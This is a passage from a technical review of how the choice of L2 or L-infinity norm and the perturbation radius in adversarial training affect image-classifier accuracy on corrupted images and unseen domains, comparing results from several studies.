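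The norm and radius define which perturbations the robustness condition allows. The largest change in loss that these perturbations can cause on each training image, averaged over all training images, must be at most $\kappa$. The first bound uses an L-infinity radius of $2r$, and the second uses an L2 radius of $2r/\kappa$.

Both bounds assume that the loss varies smoothly and stays between 0 and $M$, that the training images are independent draws from $P_0$, and that the rule linking an image to its label stays the same. To show that adversarial training produces a model robust enough for the bounds, Yi and colleagues also assume that the adversarial training loss can come close to zero and that the loss has a single peak inside the perturbation set. They call the single-peak assumption reasonable for small perturbations.

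### The bounds at the measured distances

A model trained with an L-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ can meet the condition for shifts up to $r = \varepsilon/2$. For an L2 radius $\varepsilon$, the limit is $r = \kappa\varepsilon/2$. Substituting either value gives the same quantity under the square root:

$$(2d)^{8D/\varepsilon^2+1}$$

On CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and $n$ is 50,000. Two images whose values differ by 0.1 on average have an L1 distance of 307, so $D$ is at least that large. At an L2 radius of 0.1, the expression above is then a number with more than 900,000 digits, and $n$ would have to be about as large as that number for the bound to fall below $M$. The loss can never exceed $M$, so the bound is uninformative. The square-root term drops below $M$ only at a radius above about 93, but no two images are further apart than 55 in L2 or 1 in L-infinity.

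(The exponent divides a length by a squared length, so its value depends on the units chosen for pixels. The proof seems to call for a squared ratio instead, which would make the term larger still.)

Suppose the training set were infinite, so that this term vanished. The L2 bound would still be uninformative unless $(M+1)\kappa$ were below $M$, which requires $\kappa$ to be less than 1. A training radius of 0.1 then covers shifts of less than 0.05, while the mildest corruption in the table is at 0.43. Reaching that corruption would take a radius above 0.86, and reaching the strongest brightness change would take one above 25.9. (The distances in the table come from pairing each image with its own corrupted copy. A better pairing could make the Wasserstein distance somewhat smaller, but probably not by enough to matter here.)

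The L-infinity identity does not cover the corruptions either. The best L-infinity radius that Kireev and colleagues found was 1/255, but a corruption with an average L2 distance of 0.43 must have an average largest pixel change of at least 2/255, and one with an average distance of 12.95 must have at least 60/255.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not apply to distant distributions, such as cartoon versions of photographs. The same limitation affects the CIFAR-10-C experiment they offer in support of the theory. They trained at an L2 radius of 0.17 and tested at the highest severity, where even the nearest corruption is at a distance of 2.38. Average accuracy improved, but the bounds do not explain the improvement.

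### Charging for distance instead of fixing a radius

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed radius with a price on distance. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives their objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{z}\left[L(\theta,z,y_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|z-x_i\|_2^2\right].$$

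The perturbed image $z$ may be anywhere, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from $x_i$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ replaces the radius, and a larger $\lambda$ means smaller perturbations.

Where the loss is nearly linear, the best perturbation is $g/\lambda$, where $g$ is the input gradient. With $\lambda = 20$, an image with a gradient of length 2 moves by 0.1, and an image with a gradient of length 0.2 moves by 0.01. Under a fixed radius of 0.1, both would move by 0.1. The penalty therefore concentrates the perturbation on the images to which the model is most sensitive, much as a $W_2$ limit allows some images to move further than others.

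Penalizing perturbation size with a weight $\lambda$ does not remove the difficulty with large shifts. The usual convergence guarantee requires the inner problem to have a single peak, so $\lambda$ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the curvature of the loss, but a large $\lambda$ keeps the perturbations small. Yi and colleagues object that the required $\lambda$ can be impractically large and that the accompanying bounds grow with model size. Their own bounds do not depend on model size, but this helps little when the other terms are so large.

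Wang studies a variant that needs no single peak. It adds a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularization, so that each training image gives rise to a spread of perturbed images instead of one worst case. With $\tau$ as the weight of the reward, the density of these images is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{L(\theta,z,y_i) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z-x_i\|_2^2}{\lambda\tau}\right).$$

The algorithm samples from this density in steps. Each step follows the gradient to raise the loss, pulls the image back toward the original, and adds Gaussian noise. If $\tau$ is zero, there is no noise and the method reduces to the one above. The method now has two settings to tune, and Wang says that performance on new data depends on both.

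On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang limited the perturbations to 4% of the average L2 norm of an image and varied a parameter that appears to be $\tau$. On MNIST, 0.1 gave the best accuracy under weak attacks, and 1 did better under strong ones. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 improved on the version without entropy, but a value of 1 reduced clean accuracy to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

The formula explains that collapse. If the loss is flat, the density is a Gaussian with variance $\tau$ for each pixel value. At $\tau = 1$, a typical perturbation on CIFAR-10 has length 55, the maximum distance between two images. Even $\tau = 0.01$ gives a length of 5.5, which is hard to reconcile with the 4% limit unless the sampler stopped well before reaching its theoretical density. The experiment shows that randomness can act as a second budget, but it measured errors under attack, so it doesn't show which radius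 or penalty suits unattacked, shifted data.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Another explanation is based on the distance from an image to the nearest point where the model changes its answer. Kireev and colleagues attribute it to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019). If a model makes some errors when Gaussian noise is added to an image, there must be small adversarial perturbations that also cause errors. The argument relies on concentration of measure, which implies that in high dimensions most of a Gaussian distribution lies close to any region that contains a noticeable share of it. Conversely, training that increases the distance from an image to the nearest error also reduces errors under random noise.

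A flat boundary shows the size of the effect. Let an image be at distance $b$ from the boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but only its component toward the boundary can change the model's answer, and that component has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore

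$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For a CIFAR-10 image and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise is about 5.5 long. If the decision boundary is 0.1 away from the image, the model misclassifies 16% of noisy copies. Moving the boundary to 0.2 cuts this to 2.3%. A change of 0.1 in the worst direction thus protects against most random perturbations 55 times as long. This ratio is roughly the mismatch in the table for strong Gaussian noise.

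The calculation depends on the perturbation being random. A brightness change moves all the pixel values the same way, so its component toward the boundary could be any fraction of its length. If a model is sensitive to overall brightness, a change of length 12.95 can easily cross a boundary that is 0.2 away. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism explains their results, but caution that their setting is more complicated because the corruptions vary so much. Fog and contrast don't fit this explanation well, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on both even at the smallest radius they tried.

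### Why noise augmentation is different

If the aim is to resist random changes, it seems simpler to train on random noise. Gaussian augmentation does this by adding noise to the training images. But in high dimensions the noise lies almost entirely on a thin shell. With $\sigma = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10, its length is about 2.77 and typically varies by only 0.035. Training therefore minimizes approximately

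$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\rho\|_2=\sigma\sqrt{d}}\; L(x+\rho),$$

an average over perturbations $\rho$ of one length. A low average on the shell does not guarantee a low loss inside it, even at the clean image. Adversarial training minimizes the maximum over a ball, and if the maximum is low, so is the loss everywhere in the ball.

To test this, Kireev and colleagues took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, added noise with $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.1, and plotted the average loss of four models:

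- an ordinary model
- a model trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ on every image
- a model trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on half of the images
- a model trained adversarially with an L2 radius of 0.1.

The model trained with noise on every image had its lowest loss at a $\sigma$ just under 0.05. Its loss was higher for stronger noise, as expected, but also for weaker noise and clean images. It had overfitted to the magnitude of the noise. Adding noise to only half the images reduced this problem, and the adversarially trained model did not overfit in this way.

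Overfitting to magnitude also hurt accuracy. The model trained on noise alone scored 92.5% on clean images and 80.5% on corrupted ones, while the model trained on a half-and-half mixture scored 93.2% and 85.0%. The mixture may not account for the whole difference, because the two models also used different noise levels, each chosen by a search. L2 adversarial training scored 83.4% on corrupted images, between the two. The comparison favours the noise-trained models, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, but it does not support the idea that worst-case training always beats random noise.

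The pattern was stronger on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 46.7% with noise on every image, 48.4% with L2 adversarial training and 55.2% with the mixture. But the mixture lowered clean accuracy by almost three points and did not fully eliminate the overfitting. Its loss still had a bump near $\sigma = 0.2$, about 1.6 times as high as at $\sigma = 0.45$.

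The contrast between a shell and a ball cannot be the whole explanation, because Kireev and colleagues trained with one-step attacks, which go straight to the boundary and so also place adversarial examples on a shell. But their shell was only 0.1 from the clean image, close enough for the loss to be nearly linear in between. Low loss at the edge in the worst direction then implies low loss further in. The two noise-trained models were trained on perturbations of length 2.77 and 5.54, and the loss can curve much more over those distances. Kireev and colleagues also suggest that the much larger perturbations are the likely cause, and note the resemblance to catastrophic overfitting in one-step training.

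Perturbation size does not explain everything either. When Kireev and colleagues trained on noise alone on ImageNet-100, the best noise level was the smallest they tried, 0.001, which gives the noise a length of only 0.39 in an image with 150,528 values. They still attribute the slight loss of accuracy to overfitting to the noise magnitude, though a gap of 0.8 points could also be chance.

Varying the noise level is another remedy. Ford and colleagues drew a new standard deviation between zero and a maximum for each image, so their model trained on perturbations of many lengths. Adversarial training doesn't seem to need this mixing. On CIFAR-10, training on half clean and half adversarial images did about as well as training on adversarial images alone.

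### Which accounts predict a best radius?

In the boundary account, noise causes fewer errors the further the boundary is from an image, and the argument sets no limit on that distance. The robustness terms in the Wasserstein bounds also favor more robustness without limit, since a smaller change in loss over a larger ball always gives a better guarantee.

A best radius appears only when the account includes the loss on clean images. Yi and colleagues split the adversarial loss into two parts:

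$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;=\; L(x) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\left[L(x+\delta)-L(x)\right]$$

Yi and colleagues argue that the gain in robustness outweighs the loss of clean accuracy at small radii but not at large ones. The bounds include the clean loss as $R_n$ but do not determine how quickly it rises with the radius. Yi and colleagues add the fall in clean accuracy to the theory as an experimental observation.

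They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10-C with 13 L2 radii, each twice the one before, from 0.0026 to 10.7, and nine L-infinity radii from 1/16 of a grey level to 16 grey levels. The step size was always a quarter of the radius, so the attack could reach the edge of its budget at every setting. Under both norms, accuracy rose and then fell as the radius grew for all four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital.

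The best radius was smaller for fog, brightness and contrast than for the other corruptions. Yi and colleagues speculate that these three shrink the pixel values, which makes a perturbation of a given size larger relative to them. This is plausible for contrast, which compresses the range of values, but less so for brightness, which raises them. If the best radius depends on the corruption, any single radius is a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which corruptions the test set contains.

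## How do norm and radius change accuracy on corrupted images?

Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training with a well-chosen radius raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight to nine percentage points for CIFAR-10, but by less than one point for ImageNet-100. The radius mattered much more than the norm. Under L-infinity, a radius of 1/255 gave 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while the usual defence radius of 8/255 gave 73.8%, below the 74.6% from ordinary training. The best L2 model scored 83.4%, only 0.7 points above the best L-infinity model.

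### The search over radii

Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, from scratch at each of these radii:

| Images | Norm | Radii tried |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (each divided by 255) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.08, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.5, 1 |
| ImageNet-100 | L-infinity | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 (each divided by 255) |
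| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |

Each grid was extended until the best radius was at neither end, so the best L2 radius on ImageNet-100 must be 0.05 or 0.1. Relative to image size, this is at most one-seventh of the best radius on CIFAR-10, which was 0.1.

Training lasted 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet-100, with random flips and crops as the only augmentation. The attacks took one step, except that Kireev and colleagues used ten-step PGD at 8/255 to rule out catastrophic overfitting. The poor result at that radius is therefore not a failed search. They averaged accuracy over all 15 corruptions and chose the radii on those same corruptions. The best models scored as follows, in per cent:

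| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L-infinity | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

L2 adversarial training helps more when images are more severely corrupted. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points at the mildest severity and 13.9 at the strongest. On ImageNet-100-C, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.4 points at the two mildest severities and raised it by 2.5 at the strongest. The tuned ImageNet-100 models lost almost no accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the search selected radii too small to change the model much.

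Noise accounts for about two-thirds of the accuracy gain from L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 81.6% on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and from 80.1% to 83.8% on the other 12 corruptions. The gain is therefore likely to be much smaller than the overall average if the expected shift is blur or bad weather rather than sensor noise.

If the loss were linear over such small distances, penalizing the gradient directly should work about as well as adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues tried a gradient penalty with a tuned weight and reached only 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so they doubt that this equivalence explains the gain from adversarial training. The comparison is not exact, because such penalties usually square the gradient norm and so penalize small gradients less than adversarial training does.

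### Why earlier studies found no benefit

Kireev and colleagues attribute the earlier belief that adversarial training has no effect on accuracy on corrupted images, or lowers it, to tests that used radii chosen for defence against adversarial attacks. For instance, Rusak and colleagues tested several published robust ImageNet models in 2020 and found no advantage over ordinary training on ImageNet-C. However, Ford and colleagues had already found that the CIFAR-10 models of Mądry and colleagues did improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

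The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the usual defence radius is close to the one at which adversarial training neither helps nor hurts accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues found that an L-infinity radius of 8/255 lowered this accuracy by 0.8 points and an L2 radius of 1 lowered it by 0.9. When the effect is this small, whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how good the ordinary model is.

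A later sweep shows how much the baseline matters. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 at every whole-number L-infinity radius from 1/255 to 12/255 and a wider network at the even ones. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, include four extra corruptions that most studies leave out:

| Network | Ordinary | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
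|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 58.5 | not tested | 84.0 | 82.5 | 79.7 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 68.5 |

On the 15 usual corruptions, their ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 averages 74.5% accuracy, close to the 73.8% that Kireev and colleagues measured. Adversarial training at this radius seems to add more than nine points because the ordinary model, which was poorly trained, averages only 65.0%. Its training stopped after 50 epochs, before the first learning rate cut scheduled for epoch 75, and it classified just 85.6% of clean images correctly.

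The weak baseline inflates the gains but does not affect the comparison between radii. The ResNet-18 had its highest average accuracy at a radius of 2/255, but its accuracy at 1/255 was only 0.17 points lower, a difference too small to rank the two from single runs. For the wider network, 2/255 was the smallest radius tested, so its best radius could be smaller. The sweep is consistent with Kireev and colleagues' finding that the best L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10-C is around 1/255 or 2/255, several times smaller than the defence radius.

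Sridhar and colleagues report two sets of clean accuracies for the ResNet-18 models. One stays between 83% and 89% at every radius, while the other falls from 92.3% at 1/255 to 76.5% at 12/255. The falling set is more believable, because in the other the 1/255 model scores lower on clean images than the 90.6% it achieved on images with altered brightness. In the falling set, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy narrows from about ten points at 1/255 to about seven at 12/255. Larger radii thus continue to reduce the accuracy lost to corruption, but they reduce clean accuracy by more.

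Sridhar and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the network's final layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In models trained at larger radii, the average input to these units was closer to zero, so a corruption could more easily switch a unit on or off. This is a correlation across models, and the loss of clean accuracy accounts for the decline without it.

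### Is L2 better than L-infinity?

L2's 0.7-point lead on CIFAR-10-C may be real, but the evidence is weak. Kireev and colleagues repeated training only for a different method, described below, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs. If accuracy varies that much under both norms, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, and the observed gap is 2.5 times as large. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

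Other comparisons also favor L2, but they are not conclusive. L2 led 85.5% to 84.8% on the wider network, and 88.3% to 87.8% when combined with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of an image. When training also included AugMix's consistency loss, which rewards similar predictions for differently augmented copies, both norms reached 89.0%.

The grids also favour L2 slightly. The L2 grid has four radii between 0.08 and 0.2, and accuracy varies by only half a point across them. The L-infinity grid has no radius between 1/255 and 2/255. Those two radii nearly tie in Sridhar and colleagues' sweep, which suggests that the peak may lie between them. A finer L-infinity grid might have narrowed the gap with L2.

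The evidence from ImageNet-100-C is weaker because there were no repeated runs and L-infinity training beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. The reported average accuracy for L2 training is 48.4%, which is 0.7 points above L-infinity training. However, the L2 accuracies at the five corruption severities average 48.2%, which would reduce that lead to 0.5 points.

The best L-infinity and L2 radii on CIFAR-10 give comparable perturbation budgets. They were 1/255 for L-infinity and 0.1 for L2, close to the L2 radius of 0.105 that would match the L-infinity volume. If L2 has an advantage, it therefore does not come from a much smaller or larger perturbation set.

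Yi and colleagues found that L-infinity training beat L2 training on CIFAR-10-C with a 34-layer network, the opposite of Kireev and colleagues' ranking. At the highest corruption severity, accuracy was 57.8% with ordinary training, 71.0% with L2 training and 73.8% with L-infinity training. Kireev and colleagues' corresponding figures are 57.9%, 71.8% and 71.2%, so the two sets of results differ mainly for L-infinity training.

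They used unequal budgets, with an L2 radius of 0.17 and an L-infinity radius of 2/255. An L-infinity ball with the same volume as their L2 ball would have a radius of about 1.6/255. The L2 attack may also have fallen well short of its radius, because their published algorithm doesn't normalize the gradient. With eight steps and a step size of a quarter of the radius, the perturbation reaches the boundary only if the gradients have an average length of at least 0.5, and gradients are usually much smaller for images that the model classifies confidently. If their code didn't normalize the gradient either, the L2 attacks in their larger sweep may have fallen short at every radius.

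Their clean accuracies fit this explanation. The L2 model scored 94.9% on clean images, no worse than an ordinarily trained model, whereas the L2 model of Kireev and colleagues lost 1.5 points at a smaller nominal radius. The differences by corruption also look like those between a small and a large perturbation budget. The L-infinity model scored ten points higher than the L2 model on Gaussian noise and ten points lower on fog.

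When Yi and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 and trained without pre-training, the benefit of L2 training against Gaussian noise fell from 36 points to 16, while the benefit of L-infinity training fell only from 45 to 40. If they kept the same radii, as their description implies, the enlargement made the L2 constraint seven times tighter and left the L-infinity constraint unchanged, which would explain why the L2 benefit fell more.

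On the full ImageNet, their ranking reversed, with 36.3% for L2 and 33.4% for L-infinity over all corruptions. Here the L-infinity radius of 2/255 was about six times the L2 radius of 0.25 by volume, and it cost more than five points of clean accuracy. (The 15.0% they report for ordinary training is hard to credit. It is a fifth of that model's clean accuracy, while the ordinary model of Kireev and colleagues kept more than half of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100-C. The size of the improvement over ordinary training is therefore unreliable.)

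Yi and colleagues' results thus reflect unequal budgets more than the choice of norm. The tuned comparison by Kireev and colleagues is the better guide, with L2 ahead by less than a point.

### Noise and fog need different radii

The effect of the radius on accuracy differs greatly between corruptions, which the best radius on average does not show. The table gives CIFAR-10-C accuracies from Kireev and colleagues, in per cent, at selected L2 radii. The last column gives the best of all nine settings, including ordinary training.

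| Corruption | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 0.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 0.2 |
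| Motion blur | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 0.1 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 0.1 |
| Snow | 82.8 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 0.08 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 0.05 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 0 |
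| Elastic distortion | 84.4 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 0.05 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 0.15 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 | 0.08 |
| Average | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 0.1 |

(For snow without adversarial training, the sweep prints 84.7%, but another table in the same work gives 82.8%. The printed averages fit 82.8% and suggest that two neighbouring cells were swapped.)

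Choosing the best radius for each corruption separately would give an average accuracy of 85.9%, 2.5 points higher than using a radius of 0.1 for all of them. Fog and contrast account for more than 60% of that difference. Without fog, brightness and contrast, the best single radius would be 0.15 or 0.2, which are nearly tied. The reported optimum of 0.1 therefore depends partly on which corruptions the benchmark includes.

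Sridhar and colleagues found a similar pattern under L-infinity. Accuracy was highest at a radius of 1/255 for fog, brightness, contrast, frost and elastic distortion, at 3/255 for Gaussian and impulse noise, and at 4/255 for glass blur. Training at 1/255 raised accuracy on fog slightly, from 73.2% to 75.6%, but the baseline was undertrained. The ordinary model of Kireev and colleagues scored 88.5% on fog.

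In Kireev and colleagues' results for individual corruptions, L2 training averages 85.8% accuracy on weather corruptions (usually grouped as snow, frost, fog and brightness), compared with 86.3% for ordinary training, because the loss on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost. This conflicts with their statement that L2 training helps in each of the four groups of corruptions.

Yi and colleagues speculate that smaller radii work better on fog, brightness and contrast because these corruptions shrink the pixel values. This cannot be right if taken literally, since training perturbs clean images, not the corrupted test images. A related explanation is plausible, which is that lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between one object and another, and a model trained to ignore small differences may then ignore the ones that identify the object.

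The brightness results do not require this explanation. At a radius of 0.1, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on brightened images and by 1.5 points on clean ones. Brightened images behave much like clean ones, so any radius that reduces clean accuracy can be expected to reduce accuracy on brightened images too.

The results on fog and contrast fit the explanation better. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points on fog and 12.9 on contrast, far more than on clean images. Other ways of making a model less sensitive to small changes had a similar effect. The gradient penalty lowered accuracy to 83.1% on fog and 68.1% on contrast, and training on Gaussian noise alone lowered it to 71.5% and 58.4%. The harm therefore probably comes from reduced sensitivity in general rather than from adversarial perturbations in particular. A more direct test would be to lower the contrast of images by known amounts and check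 whether the best radius falls in proportion.

Part of the harm may be avoidable. AdvProp, an L-infinity method from Xie and colleagues, trains on both clean and adversarial images but normalizes the two kinds separately. At test time it uses only the normalization learned from clean images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp did better than L2 training on fog, brightness and contrast but worse on noise. Its average accuracy was 82.9%, almost the same as with plain L-infinity training.

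### Perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm

L2 and L-infinity both measure changes to pixels, which may not match how different two images look. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) instead compares the activations that the two images produce inside a neural network. Kireev and colleagues found that, within each type of corruption except noise, LPIPS distance tracked a model's error rate more closely than L2 distance did.

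An attack limited by LPIPS is expensive, because checking the limit means running a network and there is no simple formula for projecting back into the allowed set. Kireev and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), adds a perturbation to the input and to the activations of several layers, each with its own L2 limit:

$$\max_{\delta^{(1)},\dots,\delta^{(L)}} L\big(g_L(\dots g_1(x+\delta^{(1)})\dots+\delta^{(L)}),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta^{(l)}\|_2 \le \varepsilon_l$$

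Here $g_1,\dots,g_L$ are the successive parts of the network, and layers outside the chosen set get no perturbation. The relaxation lies in allowing changes to the activations that no change to the input could produce. One gradient computation gives all the perturbations, and a single setting $\varepsilon$ fixes every limit through

$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{1}{l}\,\frac{d_l}{d_{\mathrm{in}}}\,\varepsilon,$$

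where $d_l$ is the number of activations at layer $l$ and $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the number of input values. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for L2 or L-infinity adversarial training.

RLAT reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, 0.7 and 0.4 points higher than L2 training. Its effect differed from that of a larger L2 radius. Raising the L2 radius from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy on Gaussian noise from 83.4% to 85.1% but reduced accuracy on fog from 77.5% to 71.5%. RLAT scored higher than both L2 models on Gaussian noise, at 86.0%, and its 76.7% on fog was only 0.8 points below L2 training at radius 0.1.

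Adversarial training with a perceptual distance still requires tuning the radius. Fast PAT, an earlier LPIPS method by Laidlaw and colleagues, scored 80.6% on CIFAR-10-C even after a search over radii, less than training with either pixel norm. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues had to use models that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Those models scored 71.5% on clean images and 45.2% on corrupted ones, both lower than ordinary training. The published L-infinity models also scored lower than ordinary training on ImageNet-C.

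Augmentation also changes the best radius. AugMix alone reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C, higher than any adversarial method alone, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Adding RLAT raised this to 88.5%. With DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through an altered image-to-image network, RLAT raised accuracy from 85.3% to 87.8%. The radii tried for RLAT with DeepAugment were 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05, and the best was not at either end, so it must have been 0.02. RLAT alone did best between 0.08 and 0.2, so the designer should search for the radius again after adding an augmentation.

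### Gaussian noise as a rival

Training on half clean images and half images with Gaussian noise also beat RLAT, scoring 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 55.2% on ImageNet-100-C. Kireev and colleagues present this only as an illustration, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. They warn that leaving it out of the test would not make the comparison fair, since training on it also helps with other kinds of noise.

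On the 12 CIFAR-10-C corruptions that remain after excluding the three noise types, the half-noise model averages 83.9% accuracy, L2 training 83.8% and RLAT 84.0%. The apparent advantage of noise training on CIFAR-10-C therefore comes entirely from the noise corruptions. Its much larger lead over L2 training on ImageNet-100-C, almost seven points, may have the same source, but the published averages for that dataset do not separate noise from the other corruptions.

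### Newer networks

All these sweeps used residual convolutional networks. It is still unknown whether the best radius is equally small for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. Two works from 2026 study related questions, but neither measures accuracy on corrupted images across norms or radii.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies the radius in theory and in small experiments, and expresses it as a fraction of the length of the signal that identifies the class. The adversarial training loss fell to zero at fractions of 0.02 and 0.1 but did not fall at 0.5, where the perturbation was too large for the model to learn the signal. Such an upper limit is consistent with a preference for small radii, but it does not determine which radius below the limit would give the highest accuracy on corrupted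 images.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes a transformer on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at three severities. It uses "adversarial" loosely, since the training doesn't search for worst-case perturbations and has no norm or radius to choose.

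## How do norm and radius change accuracy on new image domains?

Adversarial training on photographs can raise accuracy on artwork and sketches by six to eight percentage points, but training with the same radius can lower accuracy on new photographs by as much or more. The norm matters less than the radius. In the most direct comparison, L-infinity training was 0.7 points more accurate than L2 training on average.

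Gains on corrupted images may not carry over to new domains, and the evidence Kireev and colleagues cite is mixed. Taori and colleagues observed in 2020 that improvements on synthetic shifts do not necessarily transfer to real ones, but Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that robustness to synthetic blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs.

### Training on several domains

Alhamoud and colleagues trained models on several source domains and tested them on a domain they had held out. They used PACS, Terra Incognita and two other collections. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and VLCS combines four sets of photographs. Every model started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with weights already trained on ImageNet. The training objective mixed clean and adversarial loss:

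$$\lambda L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\lambda)\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and used 20 PGD steps. Mixing the losses weakens the budget. Where the loss is nearly linear, the maximum is about $L+\varepsilon\|g\|_q$, so the whole objective is about

$$L + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q.$$

Under a linear approximation of the loss, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples at a radius of 8/255 applies the same gradient penalty as training only on adversarial examples at 4/255. The approximation may be poor at radii this large.

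The 2022 version of the study used L-infinity radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on unattacked images from the unseen domain for the 8/255 radius.

| Dataset | ERM | L-infinity, 8/255 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 84.0 | −0.2 |
| OfficeHome | 60.6 | 56.9 | −3.7 |
| VLCS | 78.2 | 72.7 | −5.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 64.7 | 60.0 | −4.7 |

A larger radius did more harm. At 16/255, the loss on OfficeHome grew to about 6 points.

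These results don't show what a small L-infinity budget would do, because the smallest radius tested was already the usual defence radius for CIFAR-10. The L2 experiments come closer to testing a small budget, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 5. On 224-by-224 images, the usual input size for this network, L2 balls with the two smaller radii have the same volume as L-infinity balls with radii of only about 0.7/255 and 1.4/255. Alhamoud and colleagues report that adversarially trained models tended to lose accuracy on the unseen domain under L2 as well, so an oversized budget may not fully explain the losses. However, they report only a tendency, and there may have been exceptions at the smallest radius.

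The share of clean images in the loss also matters at large radii. Removing clean images altogether sharply reduced accuracy on both source and target domains. Kireev and colleagues found little difference between mixed and purely adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but they used a much smaller radius.

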